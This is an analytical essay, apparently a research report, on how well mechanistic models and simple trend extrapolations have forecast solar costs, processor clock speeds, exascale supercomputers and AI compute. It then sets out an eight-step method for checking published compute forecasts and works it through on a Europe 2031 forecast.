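A pause may still come in 2027. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 stops at 1.8 million, the record would grow only about 1.2x between February and November 2027, leaving it well below 3.1 million, the lower bound of the trend's 90% prediction interval. A new site built as quickly as Colossus 2 would have had to start by about July 2026 to prevent this, so the gap is harder to fill than the one Epoch AI saw in June. Another expansion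 could still fill it. If none does, Hyperion would bring the record back inside the interval in January 2028, provided Meta finishes on time.

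## Which kind of forecast has done better?

Neither kind of forecast has a consistently better record. Detailed models of solar power did much worse than simple cost trends. But the trend in processor speeds ended for a physical reason that engineers could calculate in advance. For AI compute, the best-documented mechanistic forecast has been accurate so far, but several simple extrapolations would have done about as well.

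### Solar power

In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022), Way, Ives and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from integrated assessment models, which represent the energy system, the economy and the climate together. The average projected decline was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell about 15% a year.

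A forecaster in 2010 could instead have extrapolated the price of solar modules, which had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Modules are only part of a system's cost, so the comparison is approximate.

| Basis of the forecast | Fall in cost per year | Cost in 2020 (2010 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the model projections | 2.6% | 77 |
| Upper limit of the model projections | 6% | 54 |
| Long-run trend in module prices | 10% | 35 |
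| Actual | 15% | 20 |

The trend would have put the 2020 cost at 1.8 times its actual value, and the average model projection put it at 3.9 times. Way and colleagues blame the models' error on limits that modellers had set by judgment, such as a floor below which costs could not fall and a cap on how fast solar could expand. A cap on expansion also keeps projected costs high in any model that uses Wright's law, because costs in such a model fall as more panels are produced.

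The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy policy, made similar errors in forecasting solar capacity. The main scenario in its 2010 *World Energy Outlook* projected about 180 GW of solar capacity worldwide in 2024. Metayer, Breyer and Fell found in a 2015 review that the world had reached that level by early 2015. Later editions started from the higher level but again projected nearly flat annual installations.

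The IEA says its scenarios show what would happen under stated policies and are not forecasts. That is a fair defence of one edition, since governments did add subsidies later, but it is less convincing for a series of editions that erred in the same direction.

Extrapolating the growth of capacity would also have been inaccurate. World capacity was about 40 GW in 2010, after growing roughly 40% a year over the previous decade. At that rate, it would have reached about 4,400 GW in 2024, but the actual total was around 2,000 GW. This extrapolation was too high by a factor of about two, while the IEA's scenario was too low by a factor of about ten.

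### Processor clock speeds

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes each second. In 2001 the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a joint planning document of the chip industry, projected that clock speeds would rise from about 1.7 GHz that year to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010. The roadmap included engineering targets as well as past data, but these figures essentially continued the past trend. Intel cancelled a 4 GHz version of its Pentium 4 in 2004, and its desktop processors still ran below 4 GHz in 2010. *Frontier vs the Exascale Report* (Kogge and Dally, 2022) describes the clock speeds of leading supercomputers as essentially flat since 2008.

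The obstacle was heat. For a chip that switches its transistors at every step,

heat per unit area ∝ transistors per unit area × C × V² × f

C is the capacitance of one transistor (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. With each new manufacturing generation, transistors became about 30% shorter and narrower. The table shows how this affects each factor.

| Factor | Change if voltage falls too | Change if voltage stays the same |
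|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit area | 2x | 2x |
| C | 0.7x | 0.7x |
| V² | 0.5x | 1x |
| f | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| Heat per unit area | 1x | 2x |

While the voltage fell, each generation of chips could run 1.4 times faster without getting hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM, who described it with colleagues in 1974. It ended in the mid-2000s because transistors designed for very low voltages leak too much current when they are off. If voltage stayed fixed and clock speeds kept rising at the same rate, chips would produce eight times as much heat per unit area after three generations.

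Engineers knew about the heat problem before clock speeds stopped rising as they had. In 2001 Pat Gelsinger of Intel warned that if chip development continued in the same way, chips would produce as much heat per unit area as a nuclear reactor by about 2005 and as the surface of the Sun by 2015. His calculation showed that faster clocks and existing designs could not both continue, but not which of the two would change. The industry's roadmap that year was still based on faster clocks.

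Chipmakers eventually stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead. The number of transistors therefore kept growing, and the transistor forecasts described in the second section stayed accurate after clock speeds stalled. Both trends came from the same factories, but a forecaster who extended them in 2001 would have been right only about transistor counts.

### The first exascale supercomputer

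The end of Dennard scaling also delayed the first exascale supercomputer, a machine that can run at 10^18 FLOP/s. In 2008 Roadrunner became the first supercomputer to pass 10^15 FLOP/s on the standard 64-bit arithmetic test that the TOP500 list uses to rank the world's fastest supercomputers. DARPA, the American military's research agency, wanted a machine a thousand times faster by 2015 that used at most 20 MW.

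DARPA's study group estimated the energy needs of processors, memory and data links from the component technologies it expected. Scientific Computing's *Power a Major Hurdle on Road to Exascale* reported the group's conclusion that technology trends at the time were not enough to reach the goal within five to ten years. The group's most ambitious design for 2015 had 166 million small processor cores and needed 67 MW, more than three times the limit.

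Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, became the first exascale machine on the TOP500 list in 2022. That was seven years after DARPA's goal and four years after the date Kogge and Dally get by extending the old TOP500 trend. The fastest machine's performance would have had to double every year from 2008 to reach exascale in 2018, but it grew about 1.6x a year.

| Design or machine | Year | Billion FLOP/s per watt | Power needed for 10^18 FLOP/s |
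|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA group's design | 2015 | 14.9 | 67 MW |
| Summit | 2018 | 14.7 | 68 MW |
| Frontier | 2022 | 52.2 | 19 MW |

DARPA's group was right that its goal was out of reach, and the trend was too optimistic. But Kogge and Dally point out that Summit, the leading American machine of 2018, could have reached exascale if its builders had made it 6.7 times larger. At that size, it would have used about as much power as the group's design. So an exascale machine was technically possible in the year the trend implied, if somebody had paid for the hardware and electricity.

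The 20 MW limit was a budget decision, and other buyers have since chosen to exceed it. Colossus 2 is now rated at 1,246 MW, about 19 times what Summit would have needed if scaled up to exascale. A forecaster who treated 20 MW as a fixed limit would have been right about government-funded supercomputers but badly wrong about AI data centres.

Slides from NERSC, an American government computing centre, show that other early estimates of an exascale machine's power needs varied widely. Extending the design trend of IBM's Blue Gene computers gave 20 MW, extending the trend of AMD's processors gave 179 MW, and another extrapolation gave 130 MW. DARPA's component-by-component count, not yet complete, was at 60 MW, close to what an exascale machine would have needed with Summit's 2018 technology. The Blue Gene figure is closest to Frontier's power use, but the match is mostly luck because Frontier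 does not descend from Blue Gene, which IBM discontinued.

DARPA's group did not foresee how builders would cut power from 67 MW to 19 MW. Kogge and Dally, who contributed to the study, list what it missed, including machines that combine ordinary processors with graphics chips, and cooling for 500-watt chips. Energy efficiency rose 3.6x in the four years between Summit and Frontier. ORNL, the laboratory that runs Frontier, attributes the success partly to more energy-efficient processors. The group had judged exascale impossible without a change of course in technology. That change came, but later than DARPA wanted.

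By 2013 forecasters could see the slowdown without a physical model. The Next Platform (2019) reports that growth in the combined performance of all 500 machines on the TOP500 list flattened that June. Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's authors, attributes this to the end of Dennard scaling. At about the same time, Horst Simon of Berkeley Lab bet $2,000 that no machine on the list would pass 10^18 FLOP/s by November 2019, according to an interview published by NERSC. He won that bet, but he was wrong about accelerators. TOP500's *No Exascale for You* records that he was also willing to bet that all ten of the fastest machines would use graphics chips or other accelerators by 2015, but several of the top ten that year had none.

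The result also depends on the definition of success. DARPA's group wanted a thousandfold gain in memory capacity and data transfer as well as in arithmetic. Frontier has less than a tenth as much memory per FLOP/s as Roadrunner had, so Kogge and Dally count the goal as met only for work that is mostly arithmetic.

Their own forecast for the next thousandfold step will need to be judged with the same care. They think no machine can feasibly reach 10^21 FLOP/s on the TOP500 test by 2036, because the arithmetic alone would use 2–3 GW. Colossus 2 already has a theoretical speed of nearly 3×10^21 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Readers could easily mistake this for a failure of the forecast, but the TOP500 test uses 64-bit operations, which take far more energy.

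### The biological-anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, published a report on when AI might transform the economy. She estimated how much compute would be needed to train such an AI, mostly by comparison with the human brain, and when a developer could afford that much. Her median estimate was about 2050.

The second part of the estimate combines several growth rates, and later data make it possible to check them separately.

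| Quantity | Cotra's assumption | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware performance per dollar | 1.32x a year (doubling every 2.5 years) | 1.35x to 1.49x a year |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion | About $700 million |
| Spending on the largest run after 2025 | 1.4x a year (doubling every two years) | Too early to tell |
| Length of training runs | No growth | 1.4x a year |
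| Algorithmic progress | About 1.3x a year | About 3x a year |

The hardware estimates are the two Epoch AI rates from earlier sections. The $700 million is a rough calculation for Grok 4, which would have needed 100,000 chips for about 145 days at the speed assumed in the first section, or 348 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each. Cotra's price and spending assumptions were therefore good. The spending assumption was more impressive, because the largest runs in 2020 cost a few million dollars and reaching $1 billion by 2025 required more than hundredfold growth.

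The forecast for algorithms was much worse. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective, uses a scorecard by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. In the scorecard, training compute grew 3.6x a year and algorithmic progress was 3.0x a year, so effective compute, which combines the two, grew 10.7x a year. According to the retrospective, Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected a total of 3.6x, but Cotra's rates in its table multiply to only about 2.4x.

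Astral Codex Ten attributes most of the error to algorithmic progress. A simple calculation suggests that growth in compute mattered almost as much. Training runs in 2020 were around a factor of 10^12 short of some of the report's requirements, and the time needed to grow by that factor is as follows.

| Growth in compute | Algorithmic progress | Effective compute | Years to grow 10^12-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
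| 1.9x (Cotra) | 1.3x (Cotra) | 2.4x | 31 |
| 1.9x (Cotra) | 3.0x (Crox) | 5.6x | 16 |
| 3.6x (Crox) | 1.3x (Cotra) | 4.7x | 18 |
| 3.6x (Crox) | 3.0x (Crox) | 10.8x | 12 |

With a 2020 start, the top row gives a date of about 2051, close to the report's median, and the bottom row gives about 2032. Correcting algorithmic progress alone moves the date 15 years earlier, and correcting compute alone moves it 13 years earlier. The calculation is unfair to Cotra in one respect, because the 1.9x includes the slower spending growth she expected after 2025, while the 3.6x comes from earlier years, for which she also expected rapid growth. If spending on training slows as she assumed, the corrected dates are too early.

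Cotra forecast slower algorithmic progress than the measured trend she started from. In her main source, the compute needed to match an old image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, an improvement of 1.7x a year. She suspected that such a narrow task would exaggerate progress, so she lowered the rate to about 1.3x. Both rates were too low, but the measured one was closer. According to the retrospective, measured progress differs by about a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks, and the image task was an easy one.

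The report gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as the retrospective's current median. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised the model for treating the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers. Using a range for each rate would have widened the final range, for the same reason that an uncertain growth rate widens the forecasts in the second section.

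Cotra's report combines both approaches. Its structure is mechanistic, with separate terms for spending, prices and algorithms, but the growth rates for those terms came from trends and judgment. Its most and least accurate inputs were both growth rates chosen this way, so the mechanistic structure explains little about how well the forecast did.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

The AI 2027 forecast is a better test here because it covers the same quantity that Epoch AI now estimates, the world's stock of AI compute in H100-equivalents. In April 2025, Dean forecast that production would grow 2.2x to 2.4x a year and that the stock would reach 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and 40 million a year later.

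The 2025 figure is higher than the total of just over 15 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave in January 2026, but that total was incomplete. It included only about 1.5 million for the fourth quarter, because Epoch AI's data covered only part of it. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart that apparently uses later Epoch AI data, shows 4.5 million for that quarter, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million. Adding the missing 3 million brings the total to about 18 million, and a later estimate is about 20 million.

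Other differences in definition are smaller. Dean converts chips by processing performance, which is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, while Epoch AI compares 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI says the two methods give similar ratios for most chips. Epoch AI does not account for chip retirements, whereas Dean seems to allow for some, since his stock grows slightly less than his production.

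The growth rates are a stricter test than the final stock. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* gives growth rates of 3x for the stock and 2.7x for new compute. If the stock ended 2025 at 18–20 million, these rates determine the other figures in the right-hand column.

| H100-equivalents | Dean's forecast | Implied by Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Production in 2024 | 5 million | 4.4–4.9 million |
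| Production in 2025 | 11 million | 12–13 million |
| Growth in production | 2.2x | 2.7x |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 million | 6–7 million |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 million | 18–20 million |
| Growth in stock | 2.1x | 3x |

Dean's forecast of the 2025 stock was accurate partly because his larger starting stock offset his underestimate of production growth. He counted 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, while Epoch AI's figures imply fewer than 2 million. Some of this gap exists because Dean included older chips and a wider range of makers. Those older chips will soon be too small a share of the total to offset an error in forecasting production.

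Epoch AI has not published the 2026 total needed for the next comparison. If sales grow 2.5x over the year, in line with Epoch AI's trend since 2024, they will add about 30–33 million H100-equivalents and bring the stock to 48–53 million. Dean's 40 million would then be roughly a fifth too low. His figure would be right only if sales grew 1.5x to 1.8x. That looks unlikely because Epoch AI finds that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026.

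Whether a power forecast looks too high or too low can depend on what the power figure covers. Dean forecast that AI data centres would need 15 GW in 2025. The Decoder reports that the chips in Epoch AI's January count needed over 10 GW, which makes Dean's forecast look 50% too high. But if the 10 GW is the rated power of the chips alone, whole data centres needed about twice as much, and Dean's forecast was too low.

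### What simple trends would have given

Dean's accuracy supports the supply-chain model only if simpler methods would have done worse. A forecaster in April 2025 could have extrapolated the growth rate of 2.5x a year that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reported that month for leading machines, or Epoch AI's 2.3x for the installed stock of Nvidia chips. The forecaster could also have extrapolated the trends in production and stock from Dean's own estimates for 2023 and 2024.

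| Method | Stock at end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's supply-chain model | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| Stock grows 2.1x a year, as Dean estimated for 2024 | 18 | 38 | 82 |
| Stock grows 2.3x a year, like Nvidia's | 20 | 45 | 103 |
| Stock grows 2.5x a year, like leading supercomputers | 21 | 53 | 133 |
| Production grows 2.5x a year, as Dean estimated for 2024 | 21 | 52 | 130 |
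| Stock grows 2.3x a year from 4 million in mid-2024 | 14 | 32 | 74 |
| Epoch AI's data, with sales growing 2.5x in 2026 | 18–20 | 48–53 | – |

All but one of the extrapolations start from Dean's figure of 8.5 million at the end of 2024. The other starts from an estimate of 4 million for mid-2024, which EA Crux Project's *Compute & Hardware* attributes to Epoch AI. That starting level was close to Epoch AI's later figures, but the extrapolation's growth rate of 2.3x was too low.

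For 2025, Dean's model and the extrapolations that share its starting point are all within the uncertainty of the data. For 2026, growth of 2.5x looks best so far. Simply continuing Dean's estimate of production growth would probably have beaten his model, but in April 2025, nothing made 2.5x clearly preferable to 2.1x.

The supply-chain model should be most useful after 2027, when it predicts that growth will slow. If wafers then limit growth in chip area to 1.25x a year, as Dean expected, and efficiency still improves 1.35x a year, production will grow 1.7x a year. Over three years, it would increase fivefold, compared with nearly sixteenfold at 2.5x a year. That difference should be visible by 2030 even in uncertain sales data. The results for 2025 and 2026 provide little evidence about which forecast will be right.

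### The authors' own grades

Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, graded the whole scenario in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They measured the pace of events relative to the scenario, so a quantity that took 12 months to make six months' worth of predicted progress would score 0.5. On this scale, a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 scores 1.0, and a stock of 20 million scores about 1.2 because the scenario would have reached it one to two months later.

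Overall, they found that progress on quantitative measures ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. Growth in compute was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. They estimated that no leading company had trained a model with substantially more compute than OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure about this. So a forecast can be right about the world's total compute but wrong about the largest run.

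The overall grade depends on how much weight compute gets, since seven of the 15 predictions concerned it. Averaging over all 15 gives a pace of 75%, with a median of 84%, while averaging over categories gives 58–66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the lower result because they think compute matters less for tracking AI progress than its share of the predictions implies. The difference also indicates that their compute predictions did better than most of the others.

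The scenario's revenue forecasts were also close. OpenAI reached an annual rate of about $20 billion by the end of 2025, against a forecast of $18 billion. The scenario forecast $55 billion for the leading company in 2026, and Anthropic had reportedly passed that by July. Some predictions about capabilities were too optimistic. The scenario expected a score of 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

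Authors who grade their own predictions have an incentive to be generous, and they also decide how to interpret the vague ones. The low overall grade is some evidence that the grading here was not generous. For compute, anyone can repeat the comparison because Dean published yearly figures and defined the unit.

### How much these cases can show

With so few cases, even a lopsided result could be chance. If models and trends were equally good, so that each case was a fair coin toss, one of them would still win at least four out of five cases 38% of the time. The cases are also not independent. The end of Dennard scaling explains both the stalled clock speeds and much of the delay to exascale, so they are closer to one case than two. Many of the 2,905 solar projections came from the same few models and shared the same assumptions about cost floors, so they count as fewer than 2,905 separate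 failures.

Famous cases also form a biased sample, because people write about spectacular errors more than about ordinary successes. Suppose forecasters made 100 forecasts with detailed models and 100 with trends, and 20 of each failed badly. If writers then discussed half of the failed models, a quarter of the failed trends and one in 20 of the successes of each kind, a reader would come across ten failed and four successful models, and five failed and four successful trends. Models would seem to fail 71% of the time and trends 56%, although both failed 20% of the time. The IEA's errors are easy to find because it publishes its scenarios every year under its own name, while nobody keeps a similar record of the trend lines in consultants' slides.

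The successes cited for a forecasting method can also be selective. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that forecasts of human-level AI based on growth in computing power have a surprisingly good record, and cites the roboticist Hans Moravec among others. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. His record looks good only if the second forecast counts more than the first, and the second can't be scored yet. The same article guesses that quantitative extrapolation has done better than intuition alone. That may well be true, but it doesn't compare extrapolated trends with mechanistic models.

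A fairer test would collect every forecast of a certain type before anyone knew the results, and score both methods on the same quantities over the same periods. Hindcasts come close to this for trends. Farmer and Lafond could apply one formula to 53 technologies from many starting dates without using later data. Hindcasts are less reliable for mechanistic models, because a modeller who now reconstructs the chip supply chain of 2022 already knows that packaging became scarce in 2024 and memory in 2025, and will include both. Evidence about mechanistic forecasts therefore has to come mainly from those published at the time, and there are still very few of them for AI compute.

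## How should a published compute forecast be checked?

A reader can check most published compute forecasts with public data and simple arithmetic, in eight steps:

1. Identify the quantity and its unit.
2. Rebuild the headline number from its factors.
3. Refit the underlying trend on another window.
4. Look for factors that have a ceiling.
5. Work out what share of world chip output, electricity and investment the forecast implies.
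6. Compare the date with lead times and with orders already placed.
7. Widen the error range.
8. Name an observation that would refute the forecast within a year.

The compute forecast for Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's position in AI, suits such a check. In *Compute Forecast — Europe 2031*, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues (2026) expect the world's AI compute to grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 373 GW in 2031. They build on Dean's forecast for AI 2027 but expect slower growth, mainly because of a shortage of EUV lithography machines.

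### Quantity and unit

The forecast measures electrical capacity in gigawatts. Its starting value of 30 GW comes from Epoch AI, which added up the rated power of all AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and multiplied the sum by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other equipment. This is the power needed if all those chips were installed and running at full load. Epoch AI uses a multiplier of roughly 2 elsewhere, which would give a starting value of about 24 GW.

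Actual consumption is much lower. Uptime Intelligence, a data-centre research firm, projected that generative AI would draw 5 GW by the end of 2025, or 6.5 GW including cooling and other overheads. That projection leaves out other kinds of AI, but a reader who thought it measured the same quantity as the 30 GW figure would conclude that one of them was badly wrong.

Measuring in gigawatts also understates growth in computing power. If performance per watt keeps improving 1.25x a year, as it has for leading supercomputers, a 12-fold increase in electrical power over six years is a 47-fold increase in compute. The choice of unit also changes regional shares. Juijn and colleagues note that China has about 11.5% of world AI compute measured in gigawatts but 5% measured in H100-equivalents, because its chips are less efficient.

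### Rebuilding the headline

Juijn and colleagues expect yearly growth to slow from about 2.2x now to 1.25x by 2031. In an earlier draft, they explain that the AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, now forecasts 300 GW for 2030. Juijn and colleagues extended that forecast by one year with a logistic curve. If these numbers are read as year-end values, the forecast can be reconstructed by interpolating the values for 2027 to 2029 so that growth slows smoothly.

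| End of year | Stock (GW) | Growth | Added in the year (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 30 | – | – |
| 2026 | 66 | 2.2x | 36 |
| 2027 | 112 | 1.7x | 46 |
| 2028 | 167 | 1.5x | 55 |
| 2029 | 230 | 1.4x | 63 |
| 2030 | 300 | 1.3x | 70 |
| 2031 | 373 | 1.24x | 73 |

The headline figure can be reproduced. The last column shows that yearly sales only double between 2026 and 2031 and barely grow in the last year, which is hard to see from the growth rates alone. Dean also used a rate of 1.25x for the years after 2027, but applied it to chip production, which is a flow, while here it is the growth rate of the stock. If sales grew 1.25x a year from 46 GW in 2027, the stock would reach about 444 GW in 2031.

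The parent forecast is harder to rebuild. According to Juijn and colleagues, the AI Futures Project's 2025 estimate was 435 GW by 2030. Dean forecast 29 GW at the end of 2026 and 62 GW a year later, which implies 33 GW of new capacity in 2027. If annual additions then grow 1.25x a year, the total reaches only about 220 GW in 2030. The 435 GW estimate must therefore depend on other assumptions, such as a large rise in power per unit of chip area.

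The logistic curve also needs checking. A single logistic through 30, 300 and 373 GW levels off at about 520 GW, and Juijn and colleagues give no separate reason for a ceiling there. They used the curve for only one year, so the ceiling has little effect on their forecast. A forecast that extended the curve to 2035 would mostly reflect the assumed ceiling.

### Another window

In Epoch AI's older fit, which starts in 2022, total available computing capacity grows 3.3x a year. In the newer one, which starts in 2024, the capacity added by sales each quarter grows 2.5x a year. Dividing these rates by the 1.25x improvement in efficiency gives power growth of about 2.6x a year for total capacity and 2.0x for capacity added by sales. Total capacity tripled in H100-equivalents during 2025, which is about 2.4x in power, so sales that year added roughly 17.5 GW.

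| Window of the fit | Added in 2026 | Stock at end of 2026 | Stock at end of 2031 if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2022 (stock) | 49 GW | 79 GW | 10,000 GW |
| Since 2024 (sales) | 35 GW | 65 GW | 2,200 GW |

The trend from the newer window gives almost exactly the forecast's 66 GW for 2026. But by 2031 both trends are far above the forecast's 373 GW, and the older one is more than twice the average output of all the world's power stations. The forecast therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed slowdown, so the remaining steps should focus on that.

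### The share of chipmaking that AI can take

AI's share of leading-edge chip production is the factor with a ceiling. Juijn and colleagues estimate that about 700 EUV machines will exist by 2031 and could make 780–870 GW of AI chips from 2026 onwards if they made nothing else. Half of that capacity would give AI 390–430 GW, which they compare with their forecast of 373 GW. But that forecast includes 30 GW that already exist, so the better comparison is with 343 GW, which would take 39–44% of all EUV output over the six years.

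AI chips took about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, so their share would have to rise about fourfold on average. That is possible but could not be repeated, because once AI chips took half of the output, their supply could double only once more without new machines.

Manufacturers must also replace retired chips. If chips last five years, all 66 GW sold by the end of 2026 will be out of service by the end of 2031. Manufacturers would then have to sell 373 GW from 2027 to 2031, rather than 307 GW, and AI's share of EUV output since 2026 would be 47–52%.

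Exceeding a limit on production can refute a forecast, but staying below the limit is only weak evidence that the forecast is right. Packaging and memory, not logic chips, were the bottlenecks in 2025, and either could keep output well below what the EUV machines allow.

### Electricity and investment

A forecast in gigawatts doesn't directly give electricity use, because data centres rarely run at full power. Gartner, a research company, expects all data centres to use 565 TWh in 2026 with 132 GW of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. That is 49% of what they would use at full power all year. The table applies this ratio to AI and uses Juijn and colleagues' assumption that the United States has 69% of the total. Its investment figures are based on the costs per gigawatt of Colossus 1 ($23 billion) and Colossus 2 ($38 billion).

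| Resource | Needed in 2031 | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity | 1,600 TWh | About 31,000 TWh a year now | 5% |
| US electricity | 1,100 TWh | 4,000 TWh in 2023 | 28% |
| Investment for 73 GW | $1.7–2.8 trillion | World output of just over $100 trillion | 2–3% |

The worldwide shares look high but possible. The American share is the weakest point of the forecast, since AI data centres would need more than a quarter as much electricity as the whole country used in 2023. They may also run closer to full power than ordinary data centres, and at 80% of full power the American share would be 45%.

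Other forecasters expect lower electricity use. At the same 49%, AI alone would use about 1,290 TWh in 2030, while Gartner expects all data centres to use just over 1,200 TWh. In its main outlook, the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that electricity use by AI-focused data centres will triple. The agency thinks bottlenecks have made scenarios with faster near-term growth less likely, but that growth could be higher after 2030.

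The investment is 1.5 to 2.4 times what analysts expect the hyperscalers to spend in 2030. Those analysts have underestimated spending before, and other companies also buy chips, so this is a smaller problem than the electricity.

### Lead times and orders

A new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build, so companies would have to start soon for it to help by 2031. Power equipment also took years to arrive in mid-2025, about three for a large gas turbine and three to five for a large transformer. Developers who order now can still be ready for 2031, but will find it hard to raise the totals for 2028.

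Orders for the next year, by contrast, suggest that the forecast is cautious about chip sales. The two sets of estimates for TSMC's packaging capacity imply growth of 1.5x or 2.1x in 2027. If memory supply keeps up and each packaged wafer needs about the same power, chip sales would add 54–76 GW that year, compared with 46 GW in the reconstruction. If sales then stayed flat until 2031, the stock would reach 336–444 GW. The headline forecast is within that range, so it requires almost no growth in chip sales after 2027, even though it predicts that the stock will grow more than tenfold.

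The regional parts of the forecast depend more on announcements. Juijn and colleagues expect Europe to have almost 21 GW by 2031, based on a database of existing and announced sites, and assume that developers will build most of the announced ones. The draft estimate was about 17 GW, roughly a fifth lower. The think tank interface reports that OpenAI paused a data-centre project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, citing electricity costs and regulation. AI World notes that a planned Dutch site could be counted twice because it may become one of the EU's own "gigafactories".

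The forecast's 11% share for countries outside Europe, China and the United States comes to 41 GW. The gigawatt-scale projects that Juijn and colleagues list in those countries total about 24 GW, so smaller or unannounced sites would have to supply the other 17 GW.

### A wider range and a test

Juijn and colleagues give one number for 2031. The error formula from the second section can supply a rough range if it is applied to the 307 GW that the reconstruction adds from 2027 to 2031. Suppose yearly sales have noise of 0.30 and the average growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.15, both in natural logarithms. The variance of average sales over the five years is about

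0.30² × 2.2 + 0.15² × 3² = 0.40

The 2.2 reflects how shocks accumulate over the period, and the 3 is the average number of years for which an error in the growth rate has compounded. The 90% range for the stock is then a factor of 2.8 in either direction, or about 175 to 935 GW. The top of that range exceeds what the EUV machines could produce, so roughly 175 to 900 GW is more sensible.

Sales in 2027 can test the forecast within a year. Suppose the chips sold in the first three quarters of 2027 have at least twice the rated power of those sold in the same quarters of 2026. At that pace, sales would add 72 GW in 2027 and bring the stock to 138 GW. This doubling would count against the forecast, because the stock could then end at 373 GW only if sales fell to an average of 59 GW a year from 2028 to 2031, and Juijn and colleagues don't describe a shrinking industry. A fall in 2027 sales to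 25 GW would also count against it, because sales would then have to average 70 GW a year afterwards.

### Reconciling supply and demand

Several of these steps compare supply with one form of demand, and reconciliation does this systematically. A forecaster separately estimates how much compute suppliers can provide and how much customers will use, converts both estimates to the same unit, date and coverage, and investigates the difference. A shortage will raise prices or delay some projects, while a surplus will leave chips idle or lead suppliers to cut production.

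A well-known check is London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), which tested whether the world could make enough chips for the data centres that American utilities and grid operators expected. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the report. According to the American Public Power Association, the center has voiced concerns about the environmental impact of data centres.

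It first added up load forecasts covering 77% of the American power system, using the lowest case where there were several. In these forecasts, data-centre demand rises by 57 GW over the six years from 2025 to 2030. It then estimated that each AI chip, including its share of other equipment and cooling, needs about 1,500 watts in 2025 and 1,750 watts in 2030. Dividing the added demand by the power needed per chip gave an average of 5.8 million new chips a year. Finally, it took the 3.85 million data-centre graphics chips that Nvidia, AMD and Intel shipped in 2023 and assumed that world output would grow 10.7% a year.

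World chip output over the six years then came to 63 GW, and the United States would need 90% of it to meet the load forecasts. The country accounts for slightly less than half of world chip demand, so London Economics International concluded that the forecasts were too high.

The test is well designed because the load forecasts and the chip counts come from different sources, but its growth rate was too low. The consultancy took the rate from forecasts for the whole semiconductor industry, and AI chip production can grow much faster than that by taking wafers from other products. The consultancy's assumptions imply that world output in 2025 was less than 8 GW, while Epoch AI's data imply about 17.5 GW. If sales in 2026 follow the trend, they will bring the two-year total to about 53 GW, and the full 63 GW will be sold by early 2027. The consultancy made cautious choices at most other steps,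 but these didn't offset the low growth rate.

Using 17.5 GW for 2025 and the reconstruction above for later years gives world sales of about 288 GW, and 57 GW is only 20% of that. The conflict is now reversed, because a 69% share would give the United States about 200 GW, while the utilities' forecasts, scaled up to the whole country, come to 74 GW.

Different definitions explain part of this gap, since rated power exceeds the load a utility serves and some data centres generate their own electricity. The load forecasts also date from 2025 or earlier. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that Juijn and colleagues overestimate future capacity in the United States, worldwide, or both.

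Other evidence does suggest that the utilities' figures were too high. E3 (2025), an energy consultancy, reports that Georgia Power cut its expected additions from large customers by 6 GW in a single quarter as projects dropped out. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) compares utility forecasts with those of market analysts and finds that the utilities' data-centre figures are roughly 25 GW too high. London Economics International may therefore have been right that utilities overestimated demand, although its chip calculation doesn't show this.

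A compute forecast can also be checked against forecasts of spending. S&P Global (2026) expects annual revenue from AI infrastructure for training and inference to rise 3.8x, from $228 billion in 2025 to $868 billion in 2030. In the reconstruction, the power added each year rises 4.0x over the same period. These increases match well if the cost per gigawatt stays constant, but Colossus 2 cost much more per gigawatt than Colossus 1.

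### When two estimates are not independent

Agreement between two estimates is evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose each has an error with standard deviation s, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. Then

error of their average = s × √((1 + ρ)/2)

typical difference between them = s × √(2(1 − ρ))

Averaging two equally accurate estimates reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlated estimates look more reliable because their shared errors make them typically differ by less than half as much as independent ones would.

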